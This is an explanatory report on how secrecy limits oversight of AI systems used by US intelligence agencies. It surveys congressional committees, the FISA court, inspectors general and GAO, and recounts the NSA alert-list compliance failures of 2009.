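# Accountability for AI systems used inside intelligence agencies

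## What intelligence agencies use AI for and why outsiders cannot audit it

Intelligence agencies gather and interpret information, much of it in secret, about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats for the leaders who make security policy. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the 18 US agencies and offices that do this work, known together as the intelligence community. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources abroad; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and other geographic data. All three now use artificial intelligence, much of it on classified networks that journalists, academic researchers and the public cannot access.

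A small number of people with security clearances oversee intelligence agencies on the public's behalf. Inspectors general work inside an agency and report to both its head and Congress. Select committees of the Senate and the House question agency officials, mostly in closed session. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, reviews some kinds of surveillance in secret. Several other democracies have expert review bodies that are separate from both the agencies and the legislature. Lawmakers designed most of these arrangements to oversee human officers who open files, intercept calls and write reports. Whether the same overseers can hold an agency accountable for software that does part of this work depends first on what the software does.

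### Where AI enters intelligence work

Intelligence agencies handle data in a rough sequence. They collect it from satellites, intercepted messages, human sources and public material. Staff then process it into a usable form (by translating it, for instance), search it, analyse what they find, and report the result to a reader such as a military commander or the president. Officials have described current or planned uses of AI at nearly every step.

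NGA has been the most open. Its best-known system, NGA Maven, uses computer vision, software that learns from labelled examples to pick out objects in pictures. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the military had more drone video and satellite imagery than its people could look at. NGA took over the imagery side in January 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that detects, identifies and characterises objects in images and video. NGA also plans a service that will continuously propose options to collection managers, the staff who decide where satellites look next. In May 2025 the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said Maven had 20,000 active users, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025).

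A month later Whitworth said NGA had gone further and begun to circulate intelligence products that no person had worked on. Their label includes the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that NGA could not publicly release a picture of the label or its full text.

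In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave a rare public account of the agency's AI plans at a conference. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* mentions data processing and language translation among them. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis software would help draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, and sort incoming material by how much it deserves a person's attention. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. These agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps, such as searches and drafting, with little human direction.

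Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says a machine wrote the same report with no human involvement. Defense One's wording leaves open the possibility that an analyst chose the sources, gave the instructions and edited the text. Outsiders cannot determine whether this happened, because they cannot read the report or the record of how it was produced.

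There is less information about the NSA. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) relays press reports, based on unnamed sources, of a reorganisation due to start in October 2026 that would give the agency a mission centre for AI. This indicates that AI is a priority, but not which tasks the NSA has handed to software or how well the software performs them.

### What accountability requires and what secrecy takes away

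Political scientists commonly define accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain a decision, someone else has enough information and independence to judge the explanation and reject it, and consequences can follow. These could include a correction, a reprimand, compensation, or an order to switch the system off. Suppose an image model labels a farm vehicle as a missile launcher, or a triage tool ranks an intercepted warning so low that nobody reads it. The agency is accountable for the error if an official has to explain why staff relied on the tool, someone who was not involved in the decision can test that explanation, and a bad explanation has consequences.

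Secrecy works against all three parts in more than one way. Under US rules, officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage they expect from disclosure. To see a file, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need to know, meaning that the holder of the information accepts that the person requires it for a particular task. For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, which usually cover one source or one method of collection and have their own lists of people allowed access. Two officials who both have top secret clearances and sit next to each other may therefore not be allowed to see each other's work.

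Compartmentalization first limits explanation, because an official can explain a system only to people inside the same compartment. Someone the system wrongly flagged will rarely learn that it exists. Even within the agency, an analyst may receive a model's output without access to the data that shaped it, because that data is in another compartment.

Very few people can judge a classified AI model. The agency decides who may test it, whereas thousands of outsiders probe a commercial model within days of its release, and some of them publish its failures. A cleared overseer who lacks the technical background cannot simply consult a university specialist, because the specialist has no clearance. The overseer also has to know that a system exists before asking about it.

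Much of the pressure that disciplines other public bodies depends on publicity. Newspapers cannot report, and voters cannot punish, a failure they have not heard of. A person who wants to sue must usually show that the government's conduct affected them personally, which is hard when that conduct is secret. The remaining pressure comes from overseers with security clearances, who act in private through budgets, referrals and criticism.

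Agencies have a serious reason for this secrecy. If NGA published which vehicles its models miss, and under what camouflage, it would show adversaries how to hide them. An auditor would ask for error rates early on, but they are also among the most useful information an enemy could obtain.

### The public record for civilian agencies

Civilian federal agencies, by comparison, must keep inventories of their current and planned AI uses and publish them as far as the law allows, under a 2020 executive order and the US Congress's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency management, writes the questionnaire for these inventories. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks what problem each system addresses, what it produces, who built it, what data went into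 it and whether it handles personal information.

Agencies must report more about uses they class as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Once such a system is in full use, the agency must report whether it has tested the system, assessed its impact, obtained an independent review, trained the operators and given affected people a way to appeal. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) also requires agencies to take these steps. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks any of the minimum safeguards, unless its chief AI officer waives the missing one in writing. Agencies may keep an entry out of the public version if the freedom of information law would protect it, but not to hide inefficiency, illegality or embarrassment.

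*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, over which the number of entries grew from 710 to 3,611. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over. Because the inventories have no stable identifiers, the same system can appear under a new name each year. The researchers first linked entries with matching identifiers or titles. They then scored the remaining pairs for similarity, used an algorithm to propose matches, and reviewed the most likely ones by hand. They could follow 1,332 uses from 2024 to 2025, and 150 across all three years. They compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, so that they would not mistake a question OMB had dropped for one an agency had failed to answer.

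Agencies left fewer required answers blank over time, but many of the answers carried little information. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 44 fell outside the high-impact category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. For most of the 44, agencies gave either no reason or a template sentence. Across the whole 2025 inventory, the Justice Department justified 32 classifications in identical words. Among high-impact systems already in use, 102 entries (44.9%) left the question about potential impacts blank, 94 of them from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Fewer than one in five high-impact entries reported established training for operators. For 2025, OMB had also removed two questions that an auditor would want answered: whether documentation was available for review, and whether the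 AI could act without direct human involvement.

The entry for Hurricane Score, a tool the Department of Homeland Security used in supervising people in immigration proceedings, shows both the value and the limits of the record. In 2024 the department reported a process for contesting an outcome. In 2025 it said the law precluded an appeal, and it dropped country of origin from its list of demographic features. It explained neither change. It retired the tool in July 2026. Das and colleagues studied what agencies wrote and did not observe what they did, so they cannot tell whether the system changed or only its description. They could still compare the two public answers and see that they conflict. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a system at the CIA, because there are no public answers to compare.

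### Which intelligence uses are exempt

Congress exempted intelligence agencies from the inventory law: "Nothing in this subtitle shall apply to any element of the intelligence community." A separate clause exempts the Defense Department from the inventory requirement, and that clause alone would exempt the NSA and NGA, since both belong to the department. OMB repeats both exclusions and applies a third, for AI that is a component of a national security system, whichever agency runs it. National security systems legally include government computer systems used for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons.

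Intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting their AI uses, whether or not a particular use is secret. OMB lets civilian agencies report twenty routine uses collectively, including booking travel and sorting help-desk tickets, but the CIA does not have to report even these. A mostly civilian department leaves out only its intelligence elements and its national security systems, so Homeland Security, which has an intelligence office, still lists facial matching at airports.

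Intelligence elements are exempt from both the AI inventory and OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI. They are only "encouraged", in a footnote, to follow those practices. The Defense Department is also exempt from the inventory, but unlike intelligence elements, it must report waivers of the practices. Other rules govern intelligence elements' AI, but they do not give the public a comparable record.

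The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation supplies or uses them. A tool that a private contractor builds solely for an intelligence service is therefore exempt too. But if police or a civilian ministry use the same tool for their own purposes, the act covers that use. The exemption follows the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

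The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions, but states mostly had those duties already. The exemption lets states skip the treaty's requirements for risk assessment, documentation and remedies, which are the parts an outsider could have used.

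### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, named this problem the "double black box". *The Double Black Box*, her essay in Just Security ahead of her 2025 book of the same title, describes the outer box as national security decision-making, which was already hidden from the public by classification before AI. The substitutes for public scrutiny are weak because congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system itself. Its users, and often its programmers, cannot see why it reached a given recommendation.

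When an agency that works in secret uses an AI system whose workings are hard to understand, its decisions become harder to oversee. More troubling, the officials who make those decisions no longer fully understand how they were made. An overseer who cannot see the evidence can still question the official who weighed it, but if that official relied on a model's output and cannot explain it, the overseer cannot find out from them how the decision was reached.

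Deeks describes how AI makes it harder for oversight to secure four things. To decide whether a programme is lawful, an overseer now has to work out whether the use of a particular tool complies with the law. To decide whether a policy is effective, the overseer needs to know how good the tool's predictions are. Blame is harder to assign when an algorithm contributed to the error. And an executive that can already cite classification to avoid justifying itself can now also cite the opacity of the software. These problems can arise even when officials act in good faith, because those who work in secret have the same cognitive biases as everyone else and fewer people who can correct them.

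The inner box, the model's opacity, is a more debatable obstacle to auditing than the outer box, the agency's secrecy. An auditor can measure how often a model's answers are wrong without knowing why it gave them. OMB tells civilian agencies that lack access to a vendor's code to test a system by querying it and observing the outputs. But such a test requires the system, realistic data and the correct answers, all of which an intelligence agency keeps secret. The model's opacity matters most when an overseer asks why the software flagged a particular person or building, because a good average error rate doesn't answer that question.

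Faiza Patel co-directs the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), Patel accepts Deeks's central thesis and thinks the main contribution is to show in detail how oversight fails. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report, and so may not know what to investigate. They may also have little desire to find out, because both parties agree that AI is vital to competition with China.

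Patel has reservations about Deeks's proposals. Deeks would have Congress adapt the notification rules it applies to covert action and the use of military force, but Patel points out that those rules presuppose separate, identifiable events. An AI system may run continuously, so somebody would have to define which of its outputs count as events. It is also unclear whether members of Congress and their staffs could evaluate the material if they received it. Patel doubts that the FISA court would demand training data and error rates unprompted, as Deeks supposes, or that technology companies eager for government business would restrain their customer. Deeks also observes that only the executive has imposed substantive limits on national security AI, but does not say whether those limits are any good, an assessment Patel would have liked to see.

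Patel is the more hopeful of the two about the outer box. After Congress required the government to review significant FISA court opinions for declassification, the public learned how several surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules, even though officials had long treated those programmes as too secret to discuss. Patel infers that agencies could release more about their AI than people commonly assume, including the annual inventories of high-impact AI systems that an October 2024 presidential memorandum ordered national security agencies to compile. The memorandum did not provide for publishing them.

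## 1975 to 2010: committees, courts and inspectors general with access to secrets

Between 1976 and 2010, Congress created most of the overseers who stand in for the public, often after a scandal. Before 1976, it had largely left the intelligence agencies to supervise themselves. Subcommittees of the two armed services committees were nominally responsible for overseeing the CIA, but many people thought they were too close to the agency to be objective, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*.

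### The Church Committee and the bargain that followed

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists for more than a decade, in violation of its charter. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, led the inquiry. His committee interviewed some 800 people and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. It learned that the NSA had monitored wire communications to and from the United States through two programmes, SHAMROCK and MINARET. It also documented COINTELPRO, an FBI programme to disrupt and discredit political groups, whose targets included Martin Luther King. In its final report, in April 1976, the committee made 96 recommendations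 and blamed the abuses mainly on a failure to apply the Constitution's checks and balances to intelligence work.

The Church Committee held most of its hearings in closed session and presented a few selected cases in public. Congress then made a similar arrangement permanent, in which a few cleared people would see secrets on the public's behalf in return for not disclosing them. No single law sets out this arrangement, and its terms differ from one institution to the next. The differences matter for AI because an overseer has to learn that a model exists, obtain its records and tell someone who can act.

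### The intelligence committees

The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 May 1976 by 72 votes to 22 (Kaiser, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1978). The House followed in 1977. The founding Senate resolution, as amended, allows up to 15 members and gives the majority party one more seat than the minority (U.S. Senate, *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*). Eight seats go to members of the committees on appropriations, armed services, foreign relations and judiciary.

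The Senate committee can subpoena witnesses and documents, take sworn testimony and hire consultants. Members can see classified material because of their office, but staff and consultants need a clearance, which the committee decides in consultation with the DNI. The committee could therefore hire a machine-learning specialist who had been cleared. Both committees also write the annual bills that authorise intelligence spending. With limited exceptions, an agency may spend money only on intelligence activities that Congress has specifically authorised. This requirement probably gives the committees more leverage than their subpoenas do.

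Since 1980 the law has required agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones they are planning, and to report failures and illegal conduct. This duty applies only as far as is consistent with protecting sensitive sources and methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) explains that law and custom also allow some notices to go to a few members rather than the whole committee. The statute doesn't define a significant activity, so an agency that moves a task from its analysts to a model decides, at least at first, whether it needs to tell the committees.

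In theory the Senate committee can publish classified information against the president's wishes. It votes to disclose, then notifies the Senate's leaders and the president. The president has five days to object personally in writing, certifying that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The committee or the two party leaders can then refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes in the open. No member may release the material alone. An internal CIA analysis of the resolution called this procedure "as good as the Executive branch could have hoped for", though it predicted constitutional questions. The House committee used a similar rule in January 2018 to release a memo criticising FBI surveillance, but President Trump did not object, so the vote did not test whether Congress would override a president.

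### The FISA court

In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created the FISA court and required the government to get its approval for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The chief justice chooses the court's members from sitting federal judges. It had seven members at first and has had eleven since 2001. To obtain a traditional order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A judge can refuse an application, demand changes or more information, and order officials to explain a violation. The government can appeal a refusal to a special court of review. The target usually knows nothing about the case, and for most of the court's history nobody has argued the other side. Since 2015 judges have been able to appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to advise them.

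The FISA court has no investigators. It rules on what the Justice Department submits, and it learns of most violations from government lawyers, who must report them under the court's rules. Judges can have an opinion published, but the executive branch first decides what to black out.

In 2008 Congress broadened the court's task. Section 702 of the amended act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The court approves the rules for choosing targets and handling the data, usually once a year, but not the individual targets. Because this is closer to reviewing a system than a warrant, the court could plausibly set conditions on software that selects targets or searches the collected messages. But its judges can set conditions only on software they know about, which in practice means software the government has described to them.

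### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. In 1974, before Church's inquiry began, Congress prohibited spending on such operations unless the president formally found them important to national security and reported them to Congress. Congress tightened the rules in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials in Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua.

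Under the current law, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must put the finding in writing. If there is no time to do so beforehand, the president must do it within 48 hours of the decision. The finding must name every agency that takes a significant part and state whether the government expects to use outsiders. It cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a statute, or approve an operation that has already taken place. The president must normally report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins.

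In extraordinary circumstances the president can instead tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees and the party leaders in each chamber. Congress created this option in 1980, after Jimmy Carter had told neither committee in advance about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, proposed notifying a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

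Since 2010, a president who limits access to a finding to eight members of Congress has had to give them written reasons and give the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both full committees or send the eight members new reasons for keeping it restricted. The law doesn't limit how many times the president can extend the restriction. If the president gives no advance notice of an action, the president must tell both full committees about it "in a timely fashion" and give reasons for the delay.

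Members of Congress cannot veto a covert action, and the 1980 law made this explicit at the urging of Senator Howard Baker. They can object in private, and over time they can persuade colleagues not to replenish the CIA's contingency fund, which usually pays for an operation at first. Supporters of the Gang of Eight think this is enough influence. Critics reply that its members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with the rest of their committee. Those limits would be a severe handicap in a briefing about AI, because without a specialist in the room, a senator would find it much harder to judge whether a model's error rate is acceptable than whether to arm a rebel group.

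Most of the AI uses that agencies have described need no finding, because the definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Image recognition, translation and report drafting fall only under the general duty to keep the committees informed. The president must also report significant changes to an approved covert action. To decide whether a change is significant, the president must consider the risk to life, the cost, the need for new authorities and the danger of exposing sources or damaging diplomatic relations, but need not consider how much of the operation software controls.

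### Inspectors general and the power to stop them

Iran-Contra also persuaded Congress that the CIA was not inclined to police itself. A 1989 law gave the agency its first independent inspector general, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Only the president can remove the inspector general, and the president must send the intelligence committees detailed reasons 30 days in advance.

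The CIA's director can nevertheless forbid an audit, investigation or subpoena, even after the inspector general has decided on it. Under the U.S. Code, the director need only determine that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general may add comments. The committees cannot reverse the order under this provision, but they know that an inquiry was blocked and can ask about it. The U.S. Code gives the secretaries of homeland security and defense similar powers over their departments' inspectors general.

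Most of the CIA inspector general's reports reach Congress through the director, who can attach comments. The inspector general must report directly to the committees in some situations, including when an inquiry focuses on a senior official or when the inspector general has tried every alternative and still cannot get important documents. The second ground could apply if the agency refused to give an auditor a model's test results. The twice-yearly reports are classified, and the inspector general cannot publish secrets on their own authority.

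A 1998 law gave intelligence employees and contractors a way to take classified complaints to Congress. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", such as a serious or flagrant abuse, a violation of law, a false statement to Congress or retaliation for reporting one of these. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count. The employee goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely. Courts cannot review these officials' decisions.

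In 2019 the acting DNI withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine because Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was not an urgent concern, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that, within the executive branch, only the inspector general can decide what is urgent. Few such complaints are filed. Fox's *Statement for the Record* (2026) reports that the intelligence community's inspector general received 52 in five fiscal years. An analyst who believed that a triage model was causing warnings to be overlooked could file one, but would have to persuade the inspector general that the problem was serious or flagrant and more than a disagreement about how far to trust software.

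In 2010 Congress created the office that received those complaints, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG), to cover programmes under the DNI's authority. Its access is broad on paper. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* entitles the IC IG to direct access to all relevant records and to any employee or contractor of any intelligence agency. An agency cannot refuse access solely because of a classification level or compartment. The IC IG can hire outside experts, and can enter an agency's premises after giving notice and coordinating with that agency's inspector general.

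The IC IG has much narrower powers to compel evidence. The office can subpoena documents from a private company and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but it cannot subpoena a government agency. It could therefore force a vendor to hand over its records on a model, but it would depend on the agency's cooperation to get the agency's own records. Officials who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs, but it is up to the DNI or another intelligence official to discipline them. The DNI can also block any IC IG inquiry on the same national security ground as the CIA's director, and has the same seven days to notify the committees. Christopher Fox, the current IC IG, told the House committee in June 2026 that he could not compel testimony and that agencies controlled access to their own systems.

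### The Government Accountability Office

Congress already had a large, experienced audit staff in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines programmes across the federal government. GAO can normally demand an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses, but it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Justice Department has argued since 1988 that when Congress created the intelligence committees, it gave them responsibility for intelligence oversight and excluded GAO.

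In 2010 Congress considered giving GAO stronger rights of access to intelligence agencies, and the White House threatened a veto. As a compromise, Congress required the DNI to write a directive on GAO's access. Intelligence Community Directive 114, issued in 2011, directs agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally to withhold information for reviews of core intelligence work, including collection operations and analytical techniques, though agencies can make exceptions. An AI system that helps analysts reach a judgment would presumably count as an analytical technique, so GAO may find it easier to examine what an agency paid for a model than how well the model works.

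### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, an influential 1984 article by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, described two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, reading documents and questioning officials to find or deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and go to court or to Congress. Legislators then respond when someone raises an alarm.

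McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols spend time on conduct that nobody objects to, and can still miss what voters care about. With alarms, other people do most of the searching, and a legislator who helps a constituent can take the credit. A lack of visible oversight could therefore mean that the alarms were working, rather than that Congress was neglecting its job.

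Secrecy weakens that argument, because most of the people who would raise an alarm know nothing about the programme. That leaves mainly insiders who use the urgent-concern route, insiders who leak, and officials who report their own agency's mistakes. The first two groups may risk their careers, and leakers also risk prison. Hersh's article was an alarm of this kind, but it appeared only after the CIA had spied on protesters for years.

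Intelligence oversight must therefore rely on patrols, which McCubbins and Schwartz would expect legislators to neglect. A committee member who spends a week on a classified audit cannot tell voters about it. Software gives the patrols more to inspect and may also remove some alarms. An analyst who thinks an order is illegal can complain, but if a model does the analyst's job, there may be nobody at that point to notice the problem.

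### What legislators in other democracies may not review

Oversight committees also need legal access to secrets, and this varies between legislatures. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined whether committees in six democracies could lawfully receive a report on an autonomous cyber weapon within 72 hours of its authorisation. All except India's defence committee have some legal access to classified material, but the laws that grant access often exclude particular operations, especially current ones. The researchers conclude that, at most, only the United States' committees could receive such a report today. They propose Canada, which they did not score, as a model for reform.

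| Country | Limit on reviewing operations, as Malik and colleagues read the law |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The committee may consider an operational matter only if it and the prime minister are satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australia | The committee may not review particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
| France | The committee may not see ongoing operations or the instructions that the authorities gave for them |
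| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can withhold some information |
| Canada | The committee may review an ongoing operation unless a minister determines that this would harm national security; the minister must give reasons, and the bar ends with the operation |

Malik and colleagues infer that agencies let legislators see secrets on condition that the legislators would not second-guess operations in progress. In Britain, the prime minister can veto scrutiny of the government that he or she leads. But the British bar on examining current operations is less absolute than their summary suggests. The subsection of the Justice and Security Act 2013 that contains the bar also allows the committee to consider a matter that the prime minister refers to it, or information that an agency volunteers. The committee could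 therefore lawfully receive a notice about a current operation, but could not insist on one.

The researchers coded the laws themselves and, as a check, had three separate instances of a language model code the same six committees. The three instances gave identical answers in 30 of 36 cases, including that only the United States clearly qualified, but their answers exactly matched the researchers' coding only 53% of the time. Their answers on whether a committee can compel evidence barely agreed with one another.

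The paper is about cyber weapons, so its conclusions apply only partly to AI that analyses intelligence. A committee barred from reviewing particular operations should still be able to ask how an agency tests its translation software, but it might not be able to check what the software got wrong in a case that is still open. Even Canada's temporary veto is a poor fit, because it depends on operations ending, and a model that filters intercepted messages may run for years. In several of these countries, expert review bodies inspect operations that legislators are not allowed to inspect.

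### Title 10 and Title 50

In the United States, the legal authority behind an operation partly determines which committee hears about it. Title 50 of the U.S. Code contains the main intelligence laws, including the rules on covert action, while Title 10 governs the armed forces. The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, so a secret operation that would require a presidential finding if the CIA carried it out may not require one if the military does.

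The military calls some of these operations "operational preparation of the environment". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) points out that they can carry the same risks of exposure and loss of life as covert action but follow different oversight procedures. In 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military activities in cyberspace count as traditional military activities rather than covert action.

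Suppose an AI system breaks into a foreign network and disrupts it. If the CIA runs the operation as a covert action, the president must normally inform the intelligence committees beforehand. If US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, runs it under Title 10, the Pentagon reports to the armed services and appropriations committees instead. Malik and colleagues describe this reporting as a quarterly briefing on all cyber operations, and contrast it with the written notice that Congress requires within 48 hours of a military operation to kill or capture a particular person. They leave out section 395 of Title 10, which also requires written notice within 48 hours for cyber operations that meet a test of sensitivity. The gap in timing is therefore smaller than they claim, but CIA and military operations are still reported to different committees, and the 48-hour notice comes after the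 operation.

Oversight of NGA Maven, the image-recognition system, is similarly divided because NGA belongs to both the intelligence community and the Defense Department. The Senate intelligence committee's founding resolution excludes tactical military intelligence that plays no part in national policymaking, whereas the House committee also oversees tactical intelligence. If Maven mislabels a vehicle and misleads only a field commander, the Senate's armed services committee would normally handle the error, but the Senate intelligence committee is responsible if the same error appears in a briefing for the president.

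## 2001 to 2014: how surveillance and interrogation programmes escaped their overseers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began to collect records of Americans' phone calls and internet use in bulk, and the CIA began to interrogate suspected terrorists in secret prisons. Inspectors general and the two intelligence committees oversaw both agencies, and from 2004 the FISA court gradually took on supervision of the NSA's bulk collection. For years these overseers had incomplete or false information about the programmes. The government has since declassified enough documents to compare what officials told the overseers with what the agencies were doing.

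### The phone records and the alert list

The phone-records programme began on the president's authority alone. The FISA court first approved it on 24 May 2006 and ordered phone companies to give the NSA their call records every day. These records were metadata, which show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. Nearly all of them concerned people who were not under investigation, which the court later acknowledged would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse approval.

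The judges agreed because the government promised strict limits on searching. The NSA could look up a number in the archive only if it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion", based on facts it could state, that the number was associated with one of the terrorist groups the court had named. For an American number, agency lawyers also had to confirm that the suspicion did not rest solely on speech or other activity protected by the First Amendment. An analyst could then trace the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

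The NSA also had an automated tool, the alert list, to help analysts decide what to look at first. Each day the software compared incoming records with phone numbers that counterterrorism analysts were following, and notified them of any match. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), the list held 17,835 numbers on 15 January 2009, of which only 1,935, about 11%, had met the court's standard. If an approved number matched, the software could then trace its contacts in the archive. If an unapproved number matched, the software only sent an alert, and an official had to find grounds for suspicion before anyone could trace the number's contacts there.

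In its first report to the court, in August 2006, the NSA said that the list contained 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number among them had met the standard. This description was wrong, but officials repeated it in similar form in every report until December 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted it had asked colleagues to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The totals were also wrong. The 27,090 numbers that the NSA reported for November 2008 came from a separate table of numbers it had approved for tracing.

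The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains that NSA lawyers had also approved the alert process. The court's orders restricted access to "archived data", which the lawyers took to mean records already in the database that analysts searched. They therefore concluded that the restrictions did not apply to comparing numbers with records as they arrived. Judge Reggie Walton of the FISA court wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". Under it, the NSA could have chosen whether to obey the orders, because it decided when and where to archive the records.

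Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem at an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009. They emailed the agency the same day to check what they had heard, and notified the court on 15 January. The NSA tried to repair the list, loaded the wrong set of numbers, and shut the process down on 24 January. Walton demanded the name of everyone in the executive branch who had known, and asked whether he should hold anyone in contempt. The Justice Department replied that nobody had broken the rules wilfully, and that the NSA had reviewed the 275 reports it had sent out from the programme and found none that traced contacts from an unapproved number. The court had only the NSA's account to rely on, but if it was right, the practical harm was limited.

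On 2 March 2009 Walton concluded that the NSA had broken its privacy rules "so frequently and systemically" that this part of the programme "has never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital, but required the government to get the court's permission for each intelligence search of the records. The only exception was a search to protect against an imminent threat to life, which the government had to report to the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

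Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, also explained the false reports to the court by saying that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture. He had ordered a full review, in which NSA staff mapped eight main components and 248 smaller ones and checked them against 93 requirements. In the resulting report, the NSA (2009) blamed "a basic lack of shared understanding" among the people who used the system, built it, gave legal advice on it and oversaw it.

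The reviewers found nine more areas of concern. The NSA's oversight staff had never audited one database of phone records because they had not known it existed. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had accounts on a shared database of search results that still contained Americans' details, which the NSA had not removed. The NSA had disabled the link to this database in 2008, but the old address still worked for anyone who had kept it. Shortly before, the NSA had discovered that another tool had been looking up unapproved numbers in the phone records since May 2006. The tool combined the results with data from other sources, so analysts could not tell that they were using records the court had restricted.

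According to the review, the NSA's overseers had focused on how analysts accessed and used the data. The alert list and the lookup tool ran automatically, so this oversight largely missed them. The alert list was still switched off when the US government submitted its *Report of the US* (2009) to the court in August. The court restored the NSA's regular access to the records the following month.

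### Internet messages under Section 702

Under Section 702 the court approves the rules of a whole programme rather than individual targets. The attorney general and the DNI first certify that the collection meets the law's conditions. The targeting rules must ensure that the agency reasonably believes each target is abroad. The agency collects messages using a "selector", such as the target's email address. Agencies may not intentionally collect a message if they know the sender and all the recipients are in the United States.

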